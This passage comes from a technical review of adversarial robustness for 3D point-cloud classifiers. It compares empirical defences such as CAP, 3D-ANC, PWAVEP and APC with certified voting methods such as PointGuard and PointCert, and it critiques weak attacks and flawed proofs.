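CAP may be less robust than this suggests. In the same test, statistical outlier removal alone lowered the average attack success rate to 9.2%, and DUP-Net lowered it to 7.3%. An adaptive attack defeats DUP-Net completely, so a low success rate in this test is weak evidence that a defence would withstand an adaptive attack.

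The nine attacks were standard methods, and the main text of *CAP* describes none designed to target the new pooling. Ding and colleagues strengthened one attack by reducing its penalty on distance. In their example, an L2 change of 0.6 altered the undefended network's answer, while altering CAP's took a change of 16.7, which made the object unrecognisable. The attack was inefficient against CAP, but a better objective or better gradients might find a much smaller change.

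The success rate also counts only clouds that the network assigned to the attacker's chosen class, so any other wrong label counts as a failed attack. *3D-ANC* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which shares four of CAP's six authors, retested CAP with attacks that accept any wrong label. CAP raised average accuracy over five attacks from 39.5% to 43.3% for PointNet and from 27.2% to 38.2% for DGCNN.

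### Combining defences

Also in 2023, Ji, Wang and colleagues, in *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition*, measured what several defences achieve together. They combined three:

- statistical outlier removal with the usual settings,
- a reconstruction network that learns what clean surfaces look like and moves the points back onto one,
- adversarial training on a mixture of added, removed and shifted points, which they call hybrid training.

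Combining outlier removal, a reconstruction network and hybrid training gave an average accuracy of 83.45% on ModelNet40 over eight networks and eleven attacks, compared with 75.19% for outlier removal alone and 67.06% for the undefended networks. In an ablation test, outlier removal and hybrid training did almost as well without the reconstruction network. The full combination reduced accuracy on clean data by only 0.3 percentage points for PointNet, but by 6.7 for the transformer PCT.

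Hybrid training alone averaged 79.35% and reconstruction alone 78.4%, but at least one of these figures may be wrong. For four of the eight networks, the two defences have identical published accuracies, to two decimal places, under two different attacks. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence and could be a copying error.

None of the attacks were adaptive, because Ji and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows neither the network's weights nor the defence. They computed every attack on a substitute PointNet and transferred the altered clouds. Undefended PointNet kept 71.8% accuracy when a transferred attack added 100 points, but Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *APC*, report 0.0% under a white-box attack that adds points. The benchmark's 83.45% is therefore a reasonable estimate for attackers with little knowledge, but a very loose upper bound for those who know more.

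### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Huang and colleagues' own defence, 3D-ANC, runs statistical outlier removal before the classifier, but it mainly changes the network's last layer. An ordinary last layer learns one weight vector per class, and the vectors of similar classes can end up close together. 3D-ANC instead fixes the angle between every pair of class vectors at the largest value that all pairs can share, about 91.5° for 40 classes. Training can rotate the vectors together but can't change the angles between them. Further loss terms pull each object's features towards the vector and average features of its own class, and away from those of the most similar other class.

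Accuracy over the same five attacks as in the CAP retest rose from 39.5% to 78.8% on PointNet and from 27.2% to 80.9% on DGCNN. GeoA3, which was not one of the five, still reduced accuracy to 55.3% on PointNet and 31.9% on DGCNN.

Huang and colleagues report no adaptive attack, and one result suggests that the defence should be tested against one. Under an iterative gradient attack, the fixed-angle head alone raised PointNet's accuracy from 1.6% to 78.5%. Either better separation between classes or a loss whose gradients no longer guide the attack could explain part of this gain. An attack that minimises the distance between an object's features and the nearest wrong class vector would help to distinguish these explanations.

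Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PWAVEP*, purify the cloud without any training. Their method links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and splits the coordinates into parts that vary smoothly across these links and parts that vary rapidly. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Score each point by how strongly its rapidly varying parts affect the classifier's loss, plus how much its mean neighbour distance differs from the average.
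2. For points ranked between the top 1% and the top 10%, delete the rapidly varying part with the most effect and rebuild the coordinates.
3. Remove the top 1% of points entirely.

The reasoning is that an attacker who wants to stay inconspicuous will prefer rapid variations, because for the same total movement they resemble fine surface noise, while smooth variations visibly bend the object. On PointNet, accuracy under five attacks ranged from 66.5% to 83.8%, compared with at most 5.3% without a defence. Accuracy on clean clouds fell by about 1 percentage point. Against added points, PointNet reached 91.06%, above its usual clean accuracy of 89.2%, so the percentages may refer to a selected set of test clouds.

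Li and colleagues assume an attacker with full access to the classifier, but they report no attack adapted to the purifier. Once the links and the selected points are fixed, the filtering is linear, so gradients can pass through it much as they pass through DUP-Net's filter. An attacker could also restrict the changes to smooth variations, which the filter is designed to preserve. PWAVEP would still have some value if such changes had to be more visible, but only a test can show how much more visible they would have to be.

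Jung and colleagues train a small network, also called APC, to undo the attack. For each point, the network combines features of the local neighbourhood with features of the whole cloud and computes a counter-shift, which it adds to the point's coordinates. It is trained on pairs of clean and attacked clouds, with a loss that penalises distance from the clean surface, differences from the clean cloud's classifier features, and misclassification. The network has 0.2 million parameters, and a version trained for one classifier can protect other classifiers.

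When Jung and colleagues trained the defence on a single type of attack, accuracy averaged 86.2% against that type and 74.8% against the others. They therefore trained the final version on three types. Over eleven attacks, its accuracy averaged 84.7% with PointNet and 83.4% with DGCNN.

DUP-Net still averages 72.3% on PointNet in this comparison, which suggests that the attacks target the classifier without the defence. APC consists of differentiable layers, so an attacker who knows its weights can compute gradients through both APC and the classifier without the approximation that DUP-Net required.

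The next table compares PointNet's average accuracy (%) on ModelNet40 across these studies. The averages for Ji and colleagues and for Li and colleagues come from their published results for each attack.

| Study | Attacks | No defence | Outlier removal | Study's own defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | 11, transferred | 58.2 | 71.4 | 82.4 |
| Huang and colleagues | 5 | 39.5 | 45.6 | 78.8 |
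| Li and colleagues | 5 | 1.1 | 66.0 | 76.6 |
| Jung and colleagues | 11 | 6.0 | 65.8 | 84.7 |

The accuracy of undefended PointNet ranges from 1.1% to 58.2%, and outlier removal raises it by 6 to 65 percentage points. These differences come mostly from the choice and strength of the attacks, so the last column can't be used to rank the defences.

The 2026 method of Alonso and colleagues, which raised robust accuracy by about 20 points on ModelNet40, has no separate purification step for an attacker to bypass. It gives the network extra inputs for each point: an estimate of curvature, based on how far the point lies from the average of its neighbours, and averages of position and density over progressively wider neighbourhoods. During training, it compares each cloud with a slightly rotated and jittered copy. The extra loss term is

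(difference between the two predictions) / (squared change in the extra inputs + a small constant),

so the network pays most when its prediction changes although the local geometry hardly does.

A white-box attack on this network has to account for the extra inputs, because moving a point also changes its curvature and the averages of its neighbours. An attack that treats these inputs as fixed when computing gradients will underestimate what an attacker can do. The extra inputs also remove an advantage of plain PointNet, since an inserted point can now change the features of the real points around it.

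## Certificates against a limited number of changed points

The purifiers and training methods above have no proof of robustness, so a better attack could lower the accuracy of any of them. Certificates rule this out for attacks that change no more than a stated number of points.

### The interval certificate for median pooling

Take plain PointNet, without alignment networks, and replace the maximum with the coordinate-wise median. Changing k points then moves each channel's median by at most k ranks among the clean values. The head sees the cloud only through these medians, which gives a certificate in four steps:

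1. Compute the features of the cloud and sort each channel.
2. Read off the interval that k changed points allow in each channel.
3. For every rival class, find the smallest possible lead of the predicted class over that rival when the pooled values can lie anywhere in their intervals.
4. If all these leads are positive, no change to k points can alter the label.

Suppose the head uses two channels, a and b, and the predicted class leads its only rival by 2a − b. On the clean cloud, a is 0.4 and b is 0.2, so the lead is 0.6. If changing k points can move a only within [0.3, 0.5] and b only within [0.1, 0.4], the lead is smallest when a is 0.3 and b is 0.4. That smallest lead is 2 · 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is still positive, so these changes cannot alter the label.

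With more changed points, the intervals might widen to [0.2, 0.6] and [0, 0.5]. The smallest possible lead is then 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the proof fails, although the attacker may be unable to reach both worst values at once.

A real head has hidden layers, and the simplest way to handle them is to pass the intervals through one layer at a time. The lower end of a weighted sum is computed from the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight. The upper end is computed the opposite way. A ReLU layer then replaces negative ends with zero. The bounds get looser with each layer because this method treats each layer's inputs as if the attacker could set them independently.

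Tighter methods for bounding a network's later layers already exist. Lorenz and colleagues and Mu and colleagues use them to verify PointNet against small shifts, and so does *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), which tests 100 ModelNet40 objects with a limit of 0.005. These verifiers cover maximum and average pooling. Searches found no published certificate for median pooling, so the procedure above is only derived from known facts, and its certified accuracy has not been measured.

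Computing the certificate would take only one pass through the network plus sorting, and it puts no limit on where the changed points go. The number of channels is a weakness, because small uncertainties in 1,024 intervals can add up to more than the lead unless training also penalises wide intervals. The certificate also requires a network that processes each point separately, which rules out DGCNN.

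### Voting on labels

The published methods for certifying a classifier against changed points split or sample the cloud into many small clouds, classify each one separately and return the most common label. They do not analyse the network's internals.

Voting over small clouds is robust aggregation applied to labels instead of features. If each small cloud's label is a vector with a 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others, the average of these vectors gives each class's share of the votes. Every entry is between 0 and 1, so an attacker who controls q of m votes can change any share by at most q/m.

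The base classifier, which labels the small clouds, can be any network, even a max-pooling PointNet that a single point can fool. This is because the proof assumes that the attacker wins the vote of every small cloud they alter.

### PointGuard: votes from random subsamples

Liu, Jia and Gong (2021), in *PointGuard*, draw random subsamples of s points from a cloud of n points and take a vote over their labels. Suppose the attacker modifies k points. A subsample that contains none of them is the same as before and gets the same label. The probability that a subsample contains at least one is

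δ = 1 − C(n − k, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s points from n. Let p₁ be the probability that a random subsample gets the winning label and p₂ the probability for the runner-up. The attacker can lower p₁ by at most δ and raise p₂ by at most δ, so the label can't change if

2δ < p₁ − p₂.

Additions and deletions have their own conditions. The last column of the table gives the lead, in percentage points, that the winning label needs when the attacker changes 30 points in a cloud of 2,048 and each subsample has 16 points.

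| Attack | Condition | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| Modification | 2 · [1 − C(n − k, s) / C(n, s)] < p₁ − p₂ | 42 |
| Addition | C(n + k, s) / C(n, s) − 1 < p₁ − p₂ | 26 |
| Deletion | 1 − C(n − k, s) / C(n, s) < p₁ − p₂ | 21 |

Deleting points only removes some subsamples from the vote. Modifying points also puts new subsamples in their place, and the certificate must hold even if all of these vote for the runner-up.

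With subsamples of 16 points from a cloud of 2,048, even a unanimous vote can certify at most 86 modified points, or 4.2% of the cloud. Once the attacker modifies 87 points, more than half the subsamples are likely to contain a modified point. Smaller subsamples raise this limit, but they give the base classifier less of the object, so it makes more mistakes on clean clouds.

PointGuard classifies 10,000 random subsamples to compute a lower bound on p₁ and an upper bound on p₂. It can't compute either value exactly, because there are about 4 · 10³⁹ ways to choose 16 points from 2,048. In the standard setting, the probability that any bound for a given cloud is wrong is at most 0.0001. If the two bounds overlap, PointGuard abstains.

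The certificate is therefore probabilistic, although an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce at most 0.25 wrong certificates on average over the whole ModelNet40 test set. A second, smaller gap between the theorem and practice is that the theorem covers the exact vote over all subsamples, whereas a deployed system would also estimate the vote on the attacked cloud from a finite number of them, and could choose the wrong class when the vote is close.

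On ModelNet40, with PointNet as the base classifier, PointGuard reached 69.7% certified accuracy against 30 modified points. Against deletion, it reached 73.4% for 50 points, 64.3% for 100 and 53.5% for 150. These results depend on training the base classifier on random subsamples, because a network trained only on complete clouds is much less accurate on 16-point subsamples.

### PointCert: votes from separate groups

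Zhang and colleagues removed the random error in 2023 by replacing the overlapping subsamples with fixed groups that have no points in common. Their method, PointCert, works as follows:

1. Write the coordinates of each point as a string and apply MD5, a hash function that turns any string into a large number that looks random.
2. Divide that number by m. The remainder decides which of m groups the point belongs to.
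3. Classify each non-empty group separately.
4. Return the label with the most votes. In a tie, return the label that comes first in the numbering of the classes.

A point's group depends only on its own coordinates, so changing one point never moves another point to a different group. Adding or deleting a point affects one group, while modifying a point can affect both the group it leaves and the group it joins.

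Let τ be 1 for additions or deletions and 2 for modifications or any mixture. An attacker who changes t points affects at most τt groups. In the worst case, each of those groups switches from the winning label to the runner-up, so the winner falls from M₁ votes to M₁ − τt while the runner-up rises from M₂ to M₂ + τt. The winner keeps at least a tie if

M₁ − τt ≥ M₂ + τt, or t ≤ (M₁ − M₂) / (2τ).

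The certified number of points is the right-hand side, rounded down. If the runner-up comes before the winning class in the numbering, it would win a tie, so one vote must be subtracted from the margin before dividing.

Suppose m is 400, the winner has 300 votes, the runner-up has 60 and the remaining 40 go to other classes. The margin is 240, which certifies the label against 120 additions or 60 modifications. After 120 additions, the worst possible result is a tie at 180 votes each. If the runner-up wins ties, the certificate covers 119 additions or 59 modifications.

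The largest possible margin is 400 votes, so PointCert cannot certify more than 200 additions or 100 modifications at this setting. Zhang and colleagues used clouds of 10,000 points, so these limits are 2% and 1% of the cloud. The limit for any classifier, by comparison, is just under half the points.

A larger m would raise the ceiling but shrink the groups, which already have only 25 points on average. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, using fewer groups gave higher accuracy on clean clouds, but certified accuracy fell to zero at a smaller number of changed points. With g points per group, the ceiling for additions is 1/(2g) of the cloud, whatever the cloud's size. A cloud of 1,024 points split into groups of about 25 would therefore have a ceiling of about 20 additions, again 2%.

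The proof assumes the attacker can change the prediction for a group with a single point. If the base classifier were itself certified against one added point in every group, the attacker would need two points per group, and the certified number would roughly double. The median certificate could in principle provide this guarantee, but searches found no published work that combines the two methods.

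The hash function doesn't have to be secret, because the theorem already assumes that each inserted point lands in the group where it does the most harm. An attacker who knows the function can only choose the group, by adjusting the last digits of the point's coordinates. However, moving every point by a millionth changes every string and so reshuffles all 400 groups. The vote would probably come out much the same, since the new groups are just as random as the old ones, but the certificate doesn't guarantee this.

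### PointCert's results and the comparison with PointGuard

On ModelNet40, PointCert had a certified accuracy of 79% when an attacker could change 50 of the 10,000 points arbitrarily. PointGuard and randomised smoothing, which adds noise to every point, both had 0%. A certificate for 50 points requires a lead of 100 votes if the attacker only adds points and 200 if the attacker can mix types of change, so most correct predictions had wide margins.

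PointGuard scored zero because its subsamples were too large to certify predictions against 50 modified points. Zhang and colleagues chose settings that gave all three methods similar accuracy without an attack, which for PointGuard meant subsamples of 256 points. When each subsample contains 256 of 10,000 points, even a unanimous vote can't certify more than 26 modified points.

If both methods show the base classifier the same number of points at a time, PointGuard can certify robustness to a larger maximum share of modified points. The table gives the largest share that an attacker could modify without overturning a unanimous vote.

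| Points per vote | PointCert | PointGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| 25 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 256 | 0.10% | 0.27% |

One reason is that a modified point counts as corrupting two of PointCert's groups. The other is that an attacker can send each changed point to a different group, while in PointGuard several changed points often fall into the same random subsample and affect only one vote.

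PointGuard's own 2021 result was 69.7% against 30 modified points out of 2,048 (1.5%). Its guarantee depends almost entirely on this share, so 16-point subsamples of a 10,000-point cloud should give a similar result against about 146 modified points. PointCert's maximum there is 100. Zhang and colleagues tested PointGuard with other subsample sizes and report that with very small ones it tolerates more modified points but is much less accurate on clean clouds. Their base classifiers also had only half the usual training objects, so the two papers' percentages aren't directly comparable. PointCert's advantage is therefore best read as applying at equal clean accuracy, plus the absence of random error.

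Fixing PointGuard's random seed would also make it deterministic, but the guarantee would be weak. Its subsamples overlap, and with a fixed seed, a single added point could in the worst case enter all of them. PointCert's groups don't overlap, so an added point can enter only one group.

Reaching the 79% requires a base classifier trained on groups of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues also considered a customer who can't retrain the classifier they receive. The customer can first pass each group of roughly 25 points through a completion network, which reconstructs the whole object. The network's training loss combines the completed cloud's distance from the true cloud with the classification error on the completed cloud. Adding the network gave higher certified accuracy than applying the classifier directly to the groups, but lower than retraining it.

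Certified accuracy depended more on the hash function than on the base network. PointNet and DGCNN gave nearly the same certified accuracy, but a simple hash based on the average of a point's coordinates produced less equal group sizes than MD5 and lower certified accuracy. Classifying all 400 groups took about half a second per cloud.

### Randomised smoothing and total movement

Randomised smoothing came from image classification, where its certificates cover changes of limited combined size rather than a limited number of changed pixels. A smoothed point-cloud classifier classifies many copies of the cloud, each with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ added to every coordinate, and returns the most common label.

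If the attacker moves the cloud, the noisy copies move with it. When the movement is small compared with σ, the old and new sets of noisy clouds overlap heavily, so the votes can't differ much. With p₁ and p₂ again standing for the vote probabilities of the top two labels, the label is safe for any movement with an L2 size below

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)].

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. For example, with σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius R is 0.64. The system must estimate the probabilities from samples, as PointGuard does. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label and the permitted failure probability is 0.001, we can conclude only that p₁ is at least 0.993, which makes R about 1.23.

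An L2 guarantee offers poor protection against inserted outliers. Moving one point across a ball of diameter 2 is a change of L2 size 2, which already exceeds the certified radius of 1.23 from a unanimous vote. Moving 50 points that far gives a change of size √(50 · 2²), or about 14. For a unanimous vote to certify that radius, σ would have to be almost 6, and noise six times the radius of the object would make it unrecognisable.

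The PointGuard and PointCert evaluations convert randomised smoothing's certified radius R into a number of points by dividing R² by the square of the largest distance that a point can move. For ModelNet40, they set this distance to the diagonal of a cube with sides of 2, which is about 3.46. Certifying one changed point then requires a radius of 3.46, and certifying 50 requires 24.5. With the σ of 0.25 or 0.5 used in these comparisons, no realistic number of samples can certify even the one-point radius, so the zeros for randomised smoothing result from the conversion and hardly depend on the classifier. Smoothing also needs the same list of coordinates before and after the attack, so it can't certify additions or deletions.

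A limit on total movement suits small shifts better, but the certified radii are still small. *3DeformRS* (Pérez, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) reported average certified radii between 0.07 and 0.10 for PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN and CurveNet on ModelNet40. Spread evenly over 1,024 points, a radius of 0.10 allows each point to move by about 0.003. Xiang and colleagues' shift attack needed an average L2 change of 0.30 to reach its target class. None of the four networks had been trained on noisy clouds, so larger radii are probably achievable.

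### FreqCert and its proof

Zhou, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, propose FreqCert, which aims to certify total movement by voting. It forms the voting groups from patterns of variation across the object:

1. Link each point to its nearest neighbours and compute a set of patterns over these links, ordered from smooth to rapidly varying. Keep the 128 smoothest.
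2. For each point, find the pattern that is strongest there.
3. Divide the 128 patterns into 32 bands. For each band, draw a slice of 128 points, favouring points whose strongest pattern lies near the middle of the band.
4. Classify the 32 slices and take a vote.

A small movement should rarely change a point's strongest pattern, so most slices should keep the same points. On ModelNet40, Zhou and colleagues report certified accuracy above zero for L2 perturbations up to about 0.12, compared with 0.02 for randomised smoothing. They tested smoothing at a single noise level, σ = 0.5. Pérez and colleagues chose the best of several levels for each cloud and got an average certified radius of 0.10 with the same type of network, DGCNN. Smoothing is therefore probably stronger than Zhou and colleagues' comparison suggests.

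More seriously, the published proof does not establish FreqCert's radius. Showing that each point stays in its slices does not show that the slices keep their labels, because the points in a slice have still moved and the classifier that labels them is an ordinary DGCNN with no guarantee of its own. An attacker could alter all 32 slices at once by shifting every point slightly without changing any point's strongest pattern.

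The radius also contains an algebraic error. The condition for a single point has √K in the denominator, where K = 128 is the number of patterns. When the proof adds these conditions over several points, √K moves to the numerator. The final radius is K/2, or 64, times as large as the single-point conditions would give, and correcting this alone would reduce the radius from 0.12 to about 0.002. An earlier step relies on 2x + x² being smaller than x/2, which is false for every positive x.

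Unless someone repairs the proof, FreqCert's certified accuracy is not a lower bound on its accuracy against the worst attack. The voting scheme might still be robust in practice, but that has to be tested with attacks.

### CAP's estimate

Ding and colleagues also describe their attention-pooling defence, CAP, as certified. For each pair of classes, such as chair and table, they compare two distances in feature space. The first is the furthest that any permitted change can move a chair's features, and the second is the smallest distance between the features of any chair and any table. If the second is much larger than the first, no permitted change should make the classifier mistake a chair for a table.

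Nobody can check every chair and every permitted change, so Ding and colleagues estimate both distances from random samples. According to the *Supplementary Materials for CAP*, they add noise of up to 0.05 to each coordinate, delete a random 5% of the points, and add noisy copies of existing points. They fit a curve to the largest feature movements in the sample using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for predicting rare maxima from observed ones. They do the same for the smallest distances between classes and compute the probability that the two overlap.

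Random noise is a poor guide to what an optimiser can find. Suppose a feature responds equally to each of the 6,144 coordinates of a 2,048-point cloud. Random noise between −0.05 and 0.05 mostly cancels out, but an attacker can push every coordinate in the same direction. This changes the feature by about 136 times the standard deviation of the changes caused by random noise, which is far beyond what a curve fitted to random samples could reliably predict.

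The result is also an average over pairs of classes, so it does not describe any particular cloud. Ding and colleagues found that it agreed well with the success rates of actual attacks, so it may be useful for comparing networks. However, it is not a proof and gives no certified accuracy in the sense used here.

### Deformations and newer certificates

Some certificates cover changes to the whole object, such as rotation, twisting or tapering. These changes involve only a few parameters, so they are easier to certify than free movement of every point. Lorenz and colleagues compute bounds on the coordinates that a range of rotation angles can produce and pass those bounds through PointNet. Pérez and colleagues apply randomised smoothing to the angle, by voting over the predictions for randomly rotated copies. For rotations of up to 3° around the vertical axis and clouds of 1,024 points, the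 method based on bounds certified 37.1% of the correctly classified test objects and smoothing certified 100%, with a failure probability of 0.001 per object. PointNet had been trained on objects rotated around that axis, which helps to explain the 100%. Neither certificate applies if the attacker adds even one point.

PointCert appears to be the most recent method with a valid proof against added, deleted and modified points. A search for point-cloud certificates published since mid-2025 found only FreqCert, and *Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification*, from July 2026, still gives PointGuard as its example of a certified defence. PointCert's vote would work with a transformer as the base classifier, but searches found no certified accuracy for this combination.

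## How certified and measured robustness compare

A classifier's accuracy against the strongest possible attack lies between its certified accuracy and its empirical robust accuracy, so the gap between these two figures shows how precisely that accuracy is known. Few studies report both figures for the same classifier, test clouds and attack budget.

If classifier A's certified accuracy is higher than classifier B's accuracy under attack, A is more robust in the worst case, but a lower certified accuracy does not show that A is less robust. For example, Liu and colleagues report that PointGuard has 69.7% certified accuracy against 30 modified points out of 2,048, while an attack with the same budget reduced undefended PointNet's accuracy to 0%.

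They also set PointGuard's certified accuracy beside DUP-Net's published accuracy under a deletion attack (both in per cent).

| Points deleted | PointGuard, certified | DUP-Net, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 73.4 | 76.1 |
| 100 | 64.3 | 67.7 |
| 150 | 53.5 | 57.7 |

Liu and colleagues call these gaps small, but each is between bounds on two different classifiers. The gaps show only that DUP-Net's accuracy under the worst deletions is at most about 3 or 4 percentage points higher than PointGuard's. DUP-Net could be much less robust than PointGuard, since the deletion attack may be weak.

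### PointCert, PointGuard and smoothing under attack

Zhang and colleagues measured both kinds of accuracy for PointCert, PointGuard and randomised smoothing, using ModelNet40 clouds of 10,000 points. No existing attack was designed for these voting methods, so they adapted earlier ones:

- **Addition.** Add one point at a time. Use gradient descent to find the position that most increases the base classifier's average loss over the groups, subsamples or noisy copies that vote. The coordinates have no limit.
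- **Deletion.** Find the critical points of each small or noisy cloud, count how often each point appears among them, and delete the points with the highest counts.
- **Modification.** Delete t points with the second attack, then add t with the first.

An undefended classifier was the least robust. Adding or modifying a single point, 0.01% of the cloud, substantially lowered its accuracy. PointCert was more accurate than PointGuard and smoothing under addition, modification and mixed attacks.

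Zhang and colleagues plot these results as curves and state few exact values, but the certificate narrows the range of possible values. PointCert's certified accuracy is 79% against 50 arbitrary changes, so no attack of that size can push its accuracy below 79%. If its clean accuracy is no higher than PointNet's usual 89%, its certified and measured accuracy at this budget differ by at most about 10 percentage points. The same 79% holds against 100 additions or 100 deletions, because that guarantee requires the same lead of 200 votes.

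PointCert can certify predictions against at most 100 modified or 200 added points. Beyond these limits, its certified accuracy is zero by construction, so it provides no useful lower bound on measured accuracy.

Some of the deletion results are for attacks too large for either method to certify. PointCert's guarantee stops at 200 deleted points, and PointGuard's stops at about 227 with 256-point subsamples and 10,000 votes. PointGuard kept higher accuracy than PointCert under the deletion attack, although its certified accuracy is lower. Zhang and colleagues explain that PointCert's groups become very small after thousands of deletions. With 5,000 points deleted, the average group has about 12 points instead of 25, while each of PointGuard's subsamples still has 256. The certificates' ranking of the two methods for small attacks may therefore not hold for large ones.

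All the methods did better against deletion than against other attacks of the same size. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the deletion attack is not powerful enough. They may be right, but deletion may also be inherently less harmful, as it is for max-pooling networks.

The addition attack can probably be improved too. As described, it chooses a position that raises the average loss over PointCert's 400 groups, but the hash function sends the new point to only one group. An attacker could instead pick a group that still votes for the correct label and search for one point that changes that group's vote. The attacker could then vary the last digits of the point's coordinates until the hash function sends it to that group, which would take about 400 tries on average.

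In the earlier example, PointCert certifies a cloud with 300 votes for the winner and 60 for the runner-up against 120 additions. If every inserted point moved a vote from the winner to the runner-up, slightly more than 120 would be enough to change the prediction. If none of those votes went to the runner-up, the attacker would need about 240. The certificate for this cloud would therefore be within a factor of two of the number actually needed, provided that one point can usually change the label of a 25-point group, which nobody appears to have tested.

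### What the tightness theorems prove

PointCert and PointGuard both prove that their certificates are tight, meaning that nobody can prove robustness to more changed points from the votes alone. Certified accuracy still need not be close to accuracy against the worst attack.

Zhang and colleagues use a counterexample to prove that if PointCert certifies a prediction against t changed points, no certificate based only on the vote counts can guarantee more. They define an artificial base classifier that gives exactly the observed votes on the clean groups but switches to the runner-up on every group that the attacker alters. With t + 1 changes, the runner-up wins. The artificial classifier and the real one have the same vote counts on the clean groups, so a certificate that uses only those counts must hold for both.

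PointGuard has a similar theorem. For any number of changes above the certified number, there is a classifier consistent with the estimated vote probabilities for which the certified label loses the vote or ties.

The real base classifier may behave quite differently from the artificial one. In an extreme case, it returns "chair" for every cloud. No attack can change that answer, but PointCert certifies its prediction on a chair against only 200 additions. The theorem still holds, because a different classifier with the same 400 votes would fail after 201 additions (or 200, if it loses ties).

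Better bounds for a particular network are therefore possible, but they require information about that network, such as a proof that one added point can't change a group's label. Liu and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the base classifier as future work on PointGuard.

### How weak attacks inflate measured robustness

A new attack can greatly lower a measured upper bound on robust accuracy. Huang and colleagues reported 80.9% average accuracy for their 3D-ANC defence over five attacks on DGCNN. In a further test with a shape-invariant attack, which tries to preserve the object's geometry while shifting its points, accuracy with 3D-ANC was 28.4%. CAP scored 2.5%, the same as no defence, and DUP-Net scored 8.1%. The best result, 41.9%, came from PointCutMix, which trains the network on mixtures of two clouds.

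Averaging results over attacks also overstates a defence's robustness. An attacker needs only one attack to work, so the tightest upper bound on robust accuracy from a set of attacks is the share of objects still classified correctly under all of them. The strongest attack varies with the defence. In *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (2025), two new attacks had the best or second-best success rates against outlier removal, but a few competing attacks did better against DUP-Net.

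Searches for studies from 2025 and 2026 that report both certified and measured accuracy for the same defence found only FreqCert. Zhou and colleagues report no certified accuracy beyond a total movement of about 0.12, but over 70% accuracy under PGD at 1.0. Because the published proof has the errors described earlier, only the measured figure is usable, and it is probably a loose upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

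At a total movement of 1.25 on PointNet, FreqCert kept 78.9% accuracy under PGD and DUP-Net kept 74.8%. But in Sun and colleagues' 2020 tests, PGD with a limit of 0.01 per coordinate reduced DUP-Net to 5.4%. On 1,024 points, that limit allows a total movement of at most 0.55. The attack in the comparison with FreqCert had more than twice that budget and did far less damage, so it can't have been close to the worst attack on DUP-Net. It may also have been far from the worst attack on FreqCert.

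### How loose proofs understate robustness

Mu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison for shift attacks. On 100 test objects, they computed the largest shift per coordinate that their verifier could prove harmless, then measured the shift that two attacks needed on the same networks, which were small PointNets without alignment networks. The table gives the average certified shift and the smaller of the two attack averages.

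| Points | Pooling | Layers | Certified shift | Attack shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Maximum | 5 | 0.0137 | 0.0222 | 1.6 |
| 64 | Maximum | 9 | 0.0051 | 0.0201 | 3.9 |
| 64 | Mean | 5 | 0.0122 | 0.0222 | 1.8 |
| 64 | Mean | 9 | 0.0044 | 0.0166 | 3.8 |
| 1,024 | Maximum | 5 | 0.0135 | 0.0345 | 2.6 |
| 1,024 | Mean | 5 | 0.0145 | 0.0356 | 2.5 |

With 64 points, going from five to nine layers cuts the certified shift by almost two-thirds but the attack shift by at most a quarter. The wider gap between the two therefore probably comes mostly from the verifier, whose approximations accumulate from layer to layer. The ranges for maximum and mean pooling overlap almost completely, so these results don't show which is more robust. The attack averages are upper bounds only if the attacks succeeded on every object.

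A tighter proof can narrow the gap between certified and measured robustness without retraining the network. On the same max-pooling network with 1,024 points, Lorenz and colleagues' older verifier certified an average shift of 0.0085 and Mu and colleagues' verifier certified 0.0135, so the older figure understated the network's robustness by at least a third. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* has since tightened the approximation of max pooling again.

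Comparing certified bounds with attack results can also expose mistakes. For PointNet with alignment networks, Mu and colleagues report average certified shifts between 0.11 and 0.55 per coordinate. Attacks in other studies changed most of PointNet's predictions with shifts of about 0.05. A valid lower bound can't be that far above the upper bound set by attacks, so the coordinates may have been on a different scale, or the calculation may contain an error. These radii are best left out of comparisons with other work.

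Training affects how easy a network is to verify as well as how robust it is. Lorenz and colleagues trained PointNets on clouds of 256 points and tried to certify them against shifts of up to 0.01 per coordinate. They reported certification rates among correctly classified objects. The table shows those rates multiplied by clean accuracy, as an estimate of certified accuracy over all test objects, in per cent.

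| Training | Maximum, clean | Maximum, certified | Mean, clean | Mean, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.1 | 0 | 84.0 | 0 |
| Adversarial | 85.6 | 3 | 80.7 | 35 |
| Provable | 79.1 | 67 | 72.6 | 56 |

Provable training computes bounds on the features and penalises the network when those bounds allow a wrong label. Mean pooling leads by a wide margin after adversarial training, but maximum pooling leads after provable training. The zeros for ordinary training mean that the verifier proved nothing, not that an attack would succeed on every object.

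The verifier is probably also the main reason for the 3% certification rate with max pooling. After adversarial training, the share of correctly classified objects that could be certified with max pooling fell from 22.2% with 64 points to 3.2% with 256. With mean pooling, which the verifier handles exactly, the share fell only from 47.7% to 43.7%.

### How much certified robustness is lost to sampling

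PointGuard's allowance for sampling error reduces the number of modified points it can certify only slightly. If 90% of all 16-point subsamples from a 2,048-point cloud vote for the winner and 5% for the runner-up, the certificate would cover 69 modified points with exact probabilities. With bounds estimated from 10,000 subsamples with the same vote shares, it would cover 66. PointGuard's worst-case assumption about altered subsamples causes a larger reduction.

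Sampling matters more for smoothing when the vote is unanimous. The certified radius has no upper limit as the winner's probability approaches 1, so the number of noisy copies sets the limit. In the earlier example, 1,000 unanimous copies gave a radius of about 1.23, and 100,000 would raise it only to about 1.9.

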